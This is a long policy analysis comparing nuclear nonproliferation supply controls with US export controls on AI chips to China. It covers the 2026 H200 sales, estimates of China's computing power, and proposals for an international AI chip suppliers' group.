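From the 1960s, while CoCom still operated, the United States and the Soviet Union also worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of what became the NPT. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined Western suppliers in the London Club, while those suppliers' governments were refusing to sell it computers. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and American and Soviet pressure helped stop the test.

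Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), explain superpower cooperation on nonproliferation as collusion. Both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and each would lose influence if smaller states acquired them. Each could also pressure its own allies more easily than the other could. They could cooperate without trusting each other on anything else, provided that both preferred a world with few nuclear powers and each could supply, or refuse to supply, states that wanted nuclear weapons.

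Some of these conditions exist for AI. The United States and China both have advanced models, and neither would gain if a terrorist group used one to design a weapon. China also makes AI chips, and Huawei could start supplying other countries. If it does, a supplier group that excluded China could no longer keep chips from a buyer that both governments considered dangerous.

Including China is difficult because it still wants to buy the same chips for itself. The Soviet Union didn't need Western help to build a bomb, so the London Club could include it without giving away anything that CoCom was withholding. The two institutions had different purposes and mostly controlled different goods. A group that tried to keep H200s from terrorists with China's help, while keeping better chips from China, would be asking China to enforce an embargo against itself.

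### The H200 sales and the use of controls for bargaining

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In December, after a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. Neither nonproliferation nor denial explains these deals well. Taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less dangerous to sell, and a government that wanted the largest possible lead over China would have little reason to give up part of it for that money.

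The January 2026 rule moved H200 applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but BIS would still presume denial if Nvidia shipped the chips straight to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Nvidia must first bring them to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample and the government charges a 25 per cent import tariff, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects its share when the chips enter the country.

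Other conditions in the rule look like strategic denial. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 400,000 to China, and the limit would rise with each further American sale. The cap therefore limits China's supply relative to America's, without keeping China below any particular level of danger.

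The rule also treats a Chinese company more leniently at home than abroad. Alibaba can ask for case-by-case review of H200s going to a data centre in Hangzhou, but BIS would presume denial for chips going to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, even though American officials can inspect a site there much more easily. A policy designed purely to prevent misuse, or to keep computing power out of China, would presumably do the reverse.

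Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported a limit of 100,000 chips per company. If that limit applied to all ten, they could have bought a million chips. That would have increased China's computing power by about half, based on Epoch AI's estimate of China's stock at the end of 2025.

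Far fewer arrived. In mid-July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, and by November several large internet companies had received about that many. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. It was no longer shipping them, and she didn't explain why.

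AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with these. It cites two unnamed people who estimate that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. At roughly $30,000 a chip, those would be worth $18 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Kessler should have counted any that were there by July. Most may have arrived later, Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sales, or the estimate may be too high.

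The main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials told companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese processors. In July they reportedly indicated that they might allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and that companies should run the models on Chinese chips. Demand was strong. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, or over $100,000 a chip, about three times the price a year earlier.

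Supporters, including Nvidia, had argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's response suggests that its officials took this argument seriously. Turning away foreign technology to protect domestic manufacturers, as China did, has no parallel in nuclear history.

The bargaining has affected enforcement as well as licensing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that when Treasury officials accused the Commerce Department of moving too slowly against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The United States made a more formal trade of the same kind when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths. A control is useful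 in a negotiation only if the government is willing to give it up, and companies that know this have less reason to spend money on compliance.

### China's objections and its own controls

China rejects the nonproliferation rationale. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, its foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and of "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Both ministries also complained that the rule departed from understandings between the two sides, a complaint that makes sense only if the two governments can negotiate chip controls.

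China has built similar tools. Its Export Control Law of 2020 created a single national system, and its Unreliable Entity List restricts named foreign companies. Mariani counts 76 additions to that list in 2025, up from three the year before. In April 2025 China began to require licences for seven categories of rare earths, in response to American tariffs, and in October it announced five more. The October measures would also have required Chinese licences for some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. China paused the October measures in return for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

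Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI find that these controls go far beyond the regimes' lists. China says they serve national security and nonproliferation, but it has imposed some suddenly, and withdrawn some quickly, without a clear technical reason. It has also used them to punish Japan for remarks about Taiwan. Yet a Chinese white paper on arms control from late 2025 praises the country's part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other regimes. Both governments now defend common rules while using export controls for purposes those rules were not meant to serve.

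China has found wider support at the United Nations. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology, over the opposition of the United States and most of its allies. Further resolutions followed in 2022 and 2024. The resolutions urge states to promote peaceful trade in technology and not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. They are not binding and do not mention a right to buy AI chips, but many developing countries share the underlying complaint that rich suppliers use security as an excuse to hold them back.

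Article IV of the NPT addresses that complaint by recognising a right to peaceful nuclear energy and committing members to help one another with it, so countries that forgo nuclear weapons get something in return. Chip controls offer China no equivalent bargain, and the countries where the US fears diversion get little in return for the paperwork the controls require.

Bromley and Maletta warn that the regimes will lose legitimacy if more governments adopt controls aimed at particular states. They argue that the regimes' own lists apply to every country alike. The lists do, but licensing officers have always treated some countries much more severely than others. The warning is still plausible, because India and Mexico once distrusted the regimes as a way of denying them advanced technology and joined only after that suspicion faded. Governments in Southeast Asia could develop the same suspicion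 if Washington asks them to enforce chip controls in the name of nonproliferation. So far, no member has left a regime over the chip rules.

### Who would join under each approach

Each purpose implies a different set of members and a different place for China.

| | Nonproliferation | Strategic denial | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces restrictions | Any buyer without credible assurances | One rival and its companies | A state with something to trade |
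| How to get access | Accept inspections and limits on use | **No route** while the rivalry lasts | Make a concession |
| China's place | A member | The target | The other side of the table |
| Likely members | All suppliers of advanced chips and tools | Allies that fear China enough to lose sales | **None:** two governments negotiate alone |

A nonproliferation regime would need China as a member as soon as China could export good chips in quantity, and the United States would have to accept restrictions on some of its own customers. Transit hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia could join without taking sides. But the members would first have to agree on a use of AI so dangerous that no new actor should gain the ability to carry it out, and American rules do not yet define one.

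Strategic denial needs fewer members than nonproliferation, and they could agree more easily on the target. Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would matter most. India might want the benefits of membership without a dispute with China, and Malaysia would have little reason to join a group directed against one of its largest trading partners.

Bargaining over the controls makes even the smaller group hard to hold together. An ally that gives up sales to protect a common lead needs some assurance that Washington won't give up that lead in exchange for a tariff or a trade truce. Since 2023, the Netherlands has tightened its controls on chipmaking machines several times, while the United States has gone from banning H200 sales to China to approving ten Chinese buyers.

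## How much have supply controls slowed nuclear programmes and Chinese AI?

Supply controls have probably delayed some nuclear programmes by years and Chinese AI by months. Both estimates are uncertain because no one can observe what would have happened without the controls. The nuclear record suggests that refusing to sell works best against governments that run technical projects badly, which doesn't describe China's leading AI companies. But the machines that make advanced chips are much harder to copy than basic uranium centrifuges.

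### What would count as success

A control can prevent a programme, delay it, make it more expensive, or reveal it to other governments. People arguing about export controls often confuse these effects. The chip rules did not prevent China from building advanced AI, as DeepSeek's models show, but they may still have delayed it. The seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo stopped only a fraction of Libya's order, but it exposed the whole programme.

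The failures are also easier to see than the successes. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions look weak because the governments most afraid of them never start a weapons programme, so sanctions are imposed on those that care least about them. Miller was writing about sanctions, but the same bias affects export controls. A government that looks into buying centrifuge parts, finds it too difficult and drops the idea may leave no record.

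The effect of AI chip controls is hard to measure because they have one main target, China, and researchers can't compare it with a similar country that faced no controls.

### Could most states build a centrifuge anyway?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that technology controls can no longer reliably stop the spread of enrichment. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concludes that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that exporters could control. The machine's requirements have stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing has improved.

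Accounts of his results differ slightly, but both counts are well over half of the 20 countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that 13 of the 20 built enrichment plants without outside help.

But several of these countries, such as Italy and Sweden, were advanced industrial economies that never built a bomb. Their experience shows that the engineering was possible, but not that a poorer country could do it quickly and in secret. Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who have both written books on nuclear suppliers, argued at an event hosted by Carnegie (2010) that states seeking the bomb rarely get there on their own, according to the event's summary. Libya agreed to pay Khan's network a large sum for centrifuges, which would be odd if they were easy to make.

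Kemp argues that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not manage a research programme. He accepts that technology barriers made those weaknesses worse, so he thinks controls still have a role against badly organised governments. He would keep controls but shift effort towards addressing states' motives.

### Why later bomb projects took longer

Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that bomb projects became slower as the technology spread, which suggests that technology was not the main obstacle. He counts 17 serious projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, taking about 17 years, while six failed and Iran's outcome was still open when he wrote. In a separate article, Hymans notes that only one of the six failures, Iraq, had made much progress before it gave up.

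Hymans attributes the slowdown in nuclear programmes mostly to bad management rather than export controls. The slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections and export bans were weak, and the NSG had no dual-use list until 1992. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, since the countries that failed were richer on average than those that succeeded. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. China, much poorer and in political turmoil, tested a bomb nine years after starting, because the general in charge protected his scientists from political interference.

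The political scientist Lisa Koch gives supply controls more credit. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), she argues that they matter mainly through secondary effects. A state that cannot buy openly has to make parts itself or depend on unreliable sellers. The resulting setbacks give its leaders reasons to reconsider and other governments time to press them. Her later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, treats a weapons programme as a series of choices to speed up or cut back, and follows nine countries through periods of increasingly tight international constraints. Its evidence for what leaders were thinking is thin for secretive governments such as the Soviet Union's.

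Koch and Hymans partly disagree about how to classify the same facts. Hymans treats Iraq's dependence on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers" as part of its mismanagement. But Iraq might have found better suppliers if it had been able to buy openly, so the controls probably caused some of that failure.

### Has anyone measured the Nuclear Suppliers Group's effect?

No one seems to have isolated the NSG's effect statistically. Choi (2012) found in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics* that earlier statistical work on nuclear supply had not established reliable causal relationships. There are too few bomb projects to compare, and too much else changed at the same time. A reviewer in an ISSF roundtable on American nonproliferation policy also wrote that it is hard to separate the effect of US policy in the 1970s from that of the NSG, which was formed in the same years. The most useful data would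 be members' notices of refused licences, but these are confidential.

The best evidence that supply matters is historical. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe argues that buyers get dangerous technology on easy terms when suppliers compete, and that great powers can prevent this if they are willing to restrain the suppliers. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974 (about one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (about one every eight years), and one between 1991 and 2014 (one in 24 years).

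In Choi's case studies, Canada and the United States competed for India's business and weakened their safeguards conditions to get it. In South Korea's case, Washington persuaded Canada to insist on strict terms and kept France from selling the technology for separating plutonium. Choi's account also answers part of Hymans's objection about timing, since pressure on suppliers could slow a programme before the NSG had a proper list. But if Choi is right, American power deserves more credit than the regime.

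### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the best public breakdown. It counts chips through roughly the end of 2025 and measures them in H100-equivalents, using each chip's rated 8-bit speed.

| Source | Median estimate | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 16% |
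| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | **100%** |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models and reached nearly the same figure. An official Chinese speech, which a reader posted under the article, put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but half as many if they were counting 8-bit operations.

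Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise the total to about 3 million. Both counts end before the H200 sales of 2026. Based on Nvidia's revenue figures, those sales added perhaps 80,000 chips by late October.

Rented capacity is the largest category and one of the least certain. Distance probably doesn't make it hard to use for large training runs, since the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 trained their models there. ChinaTalk suggests that distance would be a problem, but a reader of the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which seems more likely.

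The ranges also show that the chip rules have made China's computing power harder to measure, by pushing much of it into smuggling and rental. Analysts can estimate legal sales fairly closely because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. The top of the range for legal imports is less than one and a half times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips and three times for rented ones. Nuclear controls, by contrast, gave governments better warning of secret programmes.

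### How much did the rules withhold?

Sales of the H20 give a rough idea of the controls' effect on Chinese AI. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of these weakened chips. Epoch AI values them at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 each, and estimates that their combined processing performance equals that of only about 220,000 H100s. At $30,000 a chip, the same money would have bought 600,000 H100s. By this measure, the rules cut the processing performance that Chinese companies got for their money by nearly two-thirds, though the true loss was smaller because the measure ignores the H20's fast memory.

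In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and some other restricted destinations had been contributing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue before the rules tightened. If China had kept that share of the world's AI chips, it would have had 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 instead of 2.8 million.

How far a chip shortage sets a developer back depends on how fast everyone else is growing. If the computing power behind leading models quadruples every year, roughly the pace of the early 2020s, a developer with half the chips it would otherwise have is six months behind. By the same calculation, China's shortfall puts it three to five months behind. This estimate is crude because China's share might have changed anyway, and its own government has restricted imports.

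The best publicly released Chinese models in late 2026 are some months behind the best American ones. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably wider. Export controls do not explain the whole gap, since Chinese developers were already behind before October 2022. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap without extra chips by learning from published research and rivals' models.

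The rules were also slow to have an effect. China legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s equivalent to about 217,000 H100s before the rules tightened in October 2023, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The early Chinese successes are therefore weak evidence of how well the later rules worked.

### Huawei's output and its memory problem

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power in ChinaTalk's count, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. The 910B's specified processing performance is about a third of an H100's, and the 910C's is about 77 per cent. ChinaTalk warns that no one has independently established how well the chips and their software perform in practice.

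Chinese factories may not have made all of these chips. In March 2025 CSIS, citing government officials, reported that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so Huawei would have needed about 1.9 million dies for all the chips in ChinaTalk's count. TSMC's dies could in principle have supplied nearly all of them, though some dies fail during packaging. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but a large stock of Taiwanese dies would help explain how Huawei could sell more chips than Chinese factories could produce.

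Memory also limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had obtained from foreign makers before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. A million suitable stacks a year from Chinese memory companies would be enough for only 125,000 of these chips, however many dies Huawei had in storage. In September 2025 Huawei announced its own high-bandwidth memory for chips due in 2026. This will remove the bottleneck only if Chinese factories can make the memory in large numbers, and the two main Chinese memory makers still depend on machines from ASML.

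### Do controls speed up substitution?

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that the chip rules are helping China catch up. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and practice it needs to improve. Nvidia loses money it could have spent on research. Foreign customers who fear sudden rule changes may also turn to Chinese suppliers.

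Lewis supports the argument with older cases. When the United States blocked exports of satellites and their components to China, European companies developed parts that they advertised as free of American controls. The United States also refused to sell drones to Turkey, which built its own industry and now competes in export markets. American software companies lost ground to foreign rivals until Washington relaxed its encryption controls in 1999, then recovered and became dominant. Researchers interviewed by MIT News found that North Korea's nuclear programme, which once relied heavily on foreign technology, had also become increasingly independent.

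Lewis's cases show that substitution happens, but he chose most of them because controls had failed. Many programmers can write encryption software and several countries could already build satellites, whereas only one company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Lewis counts controls on the know-how for military jet engine components among the few successes. Chipmaking has more in common with jet engines than with encryption, since it also depends on manufacturing skill that takes decades to build up.

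Supporters of controls reply that China had already committed itself to making its own chips, and ITIF's own figures support this. China created national semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first two together were as large as the third, which followed the 2022 rules. However, only the 2014 fund clearly came before American pressure, because Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Each new fund was also larger than the last, by 47 per cent and then 69 per cent, which fits an existing policy that then sped up a little. China's limits on imports of the H20 and H200, after Washington had allowed the sales, are better evidence of its commitment.

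ITIF's history of Huawei's chips also supports the case for controls more than ITIF acknowledges. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019. After American restrictions forced Huawei to move production to China, it did not release the 910B until 2022, and ITIF calls that chip a slight improvement. Nvidia more than tripled the performance of its leading chip between 2020 and 2022. In spring 2025, ITIF predicted that the 910C would match the H100, but Nvidia was by then selling the B200, which has roughly three times the rated performance of a 910C.

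The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. ITIF wants to keep the controls on chipmaking machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Banning chip sales gives Huawei more customers, while restricting machines limits how many it can serve. Both effects can be real, and these data would help to settle the dispute over which is larger.

| Data needed | Result that would favour ITIF and Lewis | Result that would favour controls |
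|---|---|---|
| Orders for Chinese chips before and after each US rule | A jump after each rule | Steady growth under existing state plans |
| Dies made in China, excluding TSMC's | Rapid growth as demand rises | Little growth despite unmet demand |
| Chinese machines in advanced chip factories | Faster adoption since 2022 | Continued dependence on imported lithography |
| Huawei's best chip against Nvidia's | A narrowing gap | A constant or widening gap |
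| Chip prices in China and abroad | Prices converge | China keeps paying much more |

Current prices suggest that the controls are limiting China's supply of advanced chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and mainland prices for the H200 roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. Buyers would have little reason to pay so much if Huawei could supply enough good substitutes. But China's own import restrictions account for some of the shortage.

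The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad should provide a better test of the substitution argument, because it targets what ChinaTalk estimates is the largest source of Chinese computing power. The argument will look much stronger if Chinese companies lose much of that capacity and Huawei quickly fills the gap, and weaker if the companies train fewer or smaller models instead.

### What a few months are worth

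By Hymans's figures, successful bomb projects took about ten years longer after 1970 than before. Even if export controls caused only a fifth of that increase, they delayed bombs by about two years, far more than the few months by which they may have delayed Chinese AI. The value of delay is also fairly steady in the nuclear case, because a bomb built ten years late is much the same weapon, and in the meantime a leader may lose power or accept a deal. Iraq's project ended because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait before the project could produce anything.

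A lead of a few months in AI matters more when models are improving quickly. If progress is slow, a country six months behind can do nearly everything the leader can. If progress is fast, six months could decide which country first finds the flaws in the other's software, or first uses AI to do most of its AI research. The lead might then grow, because the leader could use its better models to help build the next ones. It might also disappear quickly if the follower could copy the leader's published work or steal its model weights. A government that wants a lead so that it has time for safety testing gains nothing if its own companies use the lead only to move faster.

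How much weight to give the substitution argument depends on when the most important advances in AI will come. Suppose the controls keep China six months further behind until 2030, but also make Huawei a full competitor to Nvidia in 2032 instead of 2035. Someone who expects those advances before 2030 should accept that tradeoff, while someone who expects them in the mid-2030s should worry much more about strengthening Huawei.

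## What would a suppliers' group for AI chips look like?

Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ most in whether China is a member. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply of the most advanced chips and could agree on common definitions fairly quickly, but China's chip industry would grow outside their group. A group that included China could eventually cover all supply, but the United States and China would first have to agree on what they wanted to prevent. Most of the designs copy a bargain from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries get access to a technology in return for accepting checks, but it is not clear that anyone could credibly promise access to the chips.

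### The main proposals

In *COCOM's daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and Emily Weinstein propose a fifth export control regime for "techno-democracies". Its members could act on concerns that the existing regimes exclude, such as China's military-civil fusion policy. A government could join only if it had the legal power to control exports to a particular country. In return, members would drop most licence requirements on trade with one another, and most US extraterritorial rules would stop applying to their exports. *COCOM 2.0* (Bhandari, 2024) explores a similar successor to the Cold War embargo committee.

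*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a group of states that would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep chips from countries that refused to join. Democracies would form the core, but most states could join if they accepted the terms.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", the closest design to the nuclear system. An international AI agency would set safety standards, and members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The first step would be a chip registry, and as few as six companies would have to report to it.

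The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000, to be in a declared and monitored facility.

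| Proposal | Members | Controlled items | Condition of supply | Checks | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | Allied democracies | Goods, software and technology, plus named users and uses | No forbidden user or use | Members' own enforcement | Freer trade between members |
| O'Keefe | Democracies first, then most states | Chips and chipmaking tools, perhaps cloud computing and model weights | Regulation of advanced AI at home | Inspections, peer review, national intelligence | Chips, access to models, training, cash |
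| Belfield | Five supplier states, then others | The most advanced chips and the tools to make them | Approval by an AI agency | Registry, audits, on-chip features | Permission to import chips in quantity |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, then all states | AI chips and tools, plus other advanced chips for non-members | Membership | Constant monitoring of data centres and chip factories | Presumed approval of chip purchases |

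Designers of AI treaties have generally given more thought to monitoring chips than to controlling their export. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the draft treaty. Seven have a registry of chip locations and seven have on-site inspectors, but only three have export controls on AI chips.

### How the nuclear bargain would work for chips

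Countries that accept safeguards under the NPT can expect help with peaceful nuclear energy as well as access to supplies. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, says most states value the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for this help, which ranges from radiotherapy to building power plants. He was speaking to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*

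Suppose Malaysia wanted to import 50,000 advanced chips under Belfield's agreement.

1. Malaysia adopts rules for large training runs and lets the AI agency check that it enforces them.
2. The agency finds Malaysia compliant, so members can export the chips.
3. The seller enters each chip in a registry, and every later owner records any transfer.
4. Auditors visit a random selection of sites. If a chip is missing, its last recorded holder is responsible.
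5. If Malaysia breaks the rules, members stop new shipments. Malaysia keeps the chips it has, but they fall behind the latest ones within a few years.

The threat in the last step is real because a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying chips, much as a reactor's owner has to keep buying fuel.

### Who could promise the chips?

In 2023 Robichaud doubted that AI needed such a bargain, because companies seemed likely to spread AI's benefits without one. US licensing policy has since given suppliers more to offer. A Malaysian cloud company that now needs an American licence for advanced chips would value a standing right to buy them. But the United States would be offering relief from its own restriction, and other governments may resent having to earn that relief.

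A government can promise an export licence but can't guarantee delivery, because Nvidia chooses its customers and TSMC's capacity is limited. To make a convincing promise of chips, members would probably have to reserve some of the supply for countries that comply.

O'Keefe suggests other benefits, including subsidised access to advanced models and dedicated computing capacity for running them. He warns against letting a country leave the agreement and keep what it has received. Remote access solves that problem because the supplier can switch it off, but that also makes the access less valuable to a country that fears being cut off.

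Recent American behaviour justifies that fear. In June 2026, according to Brookings, a US export control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

The IAEA keeps a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which gives some protection to countries that lose their supplier through no fault of their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions it as a precedent for an AI access programme. Stockpiled chips would soon be obsolete, so an AI version would have to consist of working data centres, preferably in several countries so that no single government could shut them all down.

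Washington also makes offers that could undercut the bargain. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). A country that can buy such a package has less reason to accept international inspectors. *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter warning partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. The letter would make access depend on loyalty, which inspectors can't verify, rather than on how well a country runs its data centres.

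### A group of five suppliers

Belfield argues that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods because so few companies make them. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The companies needed to make the chips are in five places.

Taiwan's diplomatic status keeps it out of the existing regimes, but this problem is manageable. A suppliers' group does not have to be a treaty organisation, and Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* also proposes including Singapore and Israel, which have significant chip industries and are likewise outside the existing regimes.

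The five could agree on definitions quickly, since the EU has already copied most of the American formula for AI chips. Agreeing on whom to refuse would be much harder, as the allies' resistance to the MATCH Act shows. In May 2022, Wolf and Weinstein hoped to build on the allies' joint controls against Russia, but warned that China was a far more complex case. More than four years later, the allies have matched some controls but have not set up a regime.

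China's absence would matter more over time. Huawei probably can't yet meet demand at home, but once it can export chips in large numbers, a country that the five refused could buy from China and avoid the checks. O'Keefe accepts that his framework would then be "seriously weakened" unless it admitted China. The five would therefore do best to negotiate with China while they still have something it needs.

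### A group that includes China

The draft treaty shows how much the United States and China would each have to give up. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Members' purchases of AI chips would have a presumption of approval, so the United States would normally have to let Chinese data centres buy Nvidia's best chips, under inspection. Sales to countries outside the treaty would have a presumption of denial.

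Transfers of chipmaking machines would need the Council's unanimous approval, even within a member state. China could therefore block a new lithography machine for a factory in Arizona, and the United States could block one for a factory in Shanghai. If both used their vetoes freely, advanced manufacturing would stay roughly where it is now, which would suit the United States much better than China.

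The United States and China have made little progress towards a shared purpose. They discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement concerns their own armed forces, so it would not help a licensing officer decide which buyers to refuse.

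Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had limited a technology that they considered vital to their security and for which they had no military substitute. The superpowers used the NPT mainly to restrain other countries, so it isn't a counterexample.

A more modest group could follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's original guidelines, which covered sales to states without nuclear weapons and left trade between the nuclear powers largely alone. The United States and China could agree to sell large clusters to third countries only under common checks, while the United States kept its separate controls on China. China would not have to enforce an embargo against itself, but it would still want something in return, and other countries might see the arrangement as two powers dividing the market between themselves.

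Checks would also have to work between countries that don't trust each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to verify what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. Two rival blocs could each supply one processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in 1,000 would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one if 1,000 devices were compromised, and a 95 per cent chance if 3,000 were.

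No one has yet built a system that both governments would trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. They add that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

The two groups would need different things from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

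| Nuclear Suppliers Group practice | Group of five | Group with China |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of especially sensitive items | Advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools | Large clusters of the best chips |
| Safeguards as a condition of supply | Audits to prevent diversion to China | The same audits for all third countries |
| No-undercut rule | Mainly for tools, where members compete | **Essential** for chips, once Huawei competes with Nvidia |
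| Notices of refused licences | Full details, including buyers' names | Fewer details, to protect intelligence sources |
| Consensus | Workable, with a procedure for expelling members | **Risky,** so members should agree in advance how thresholds will change |

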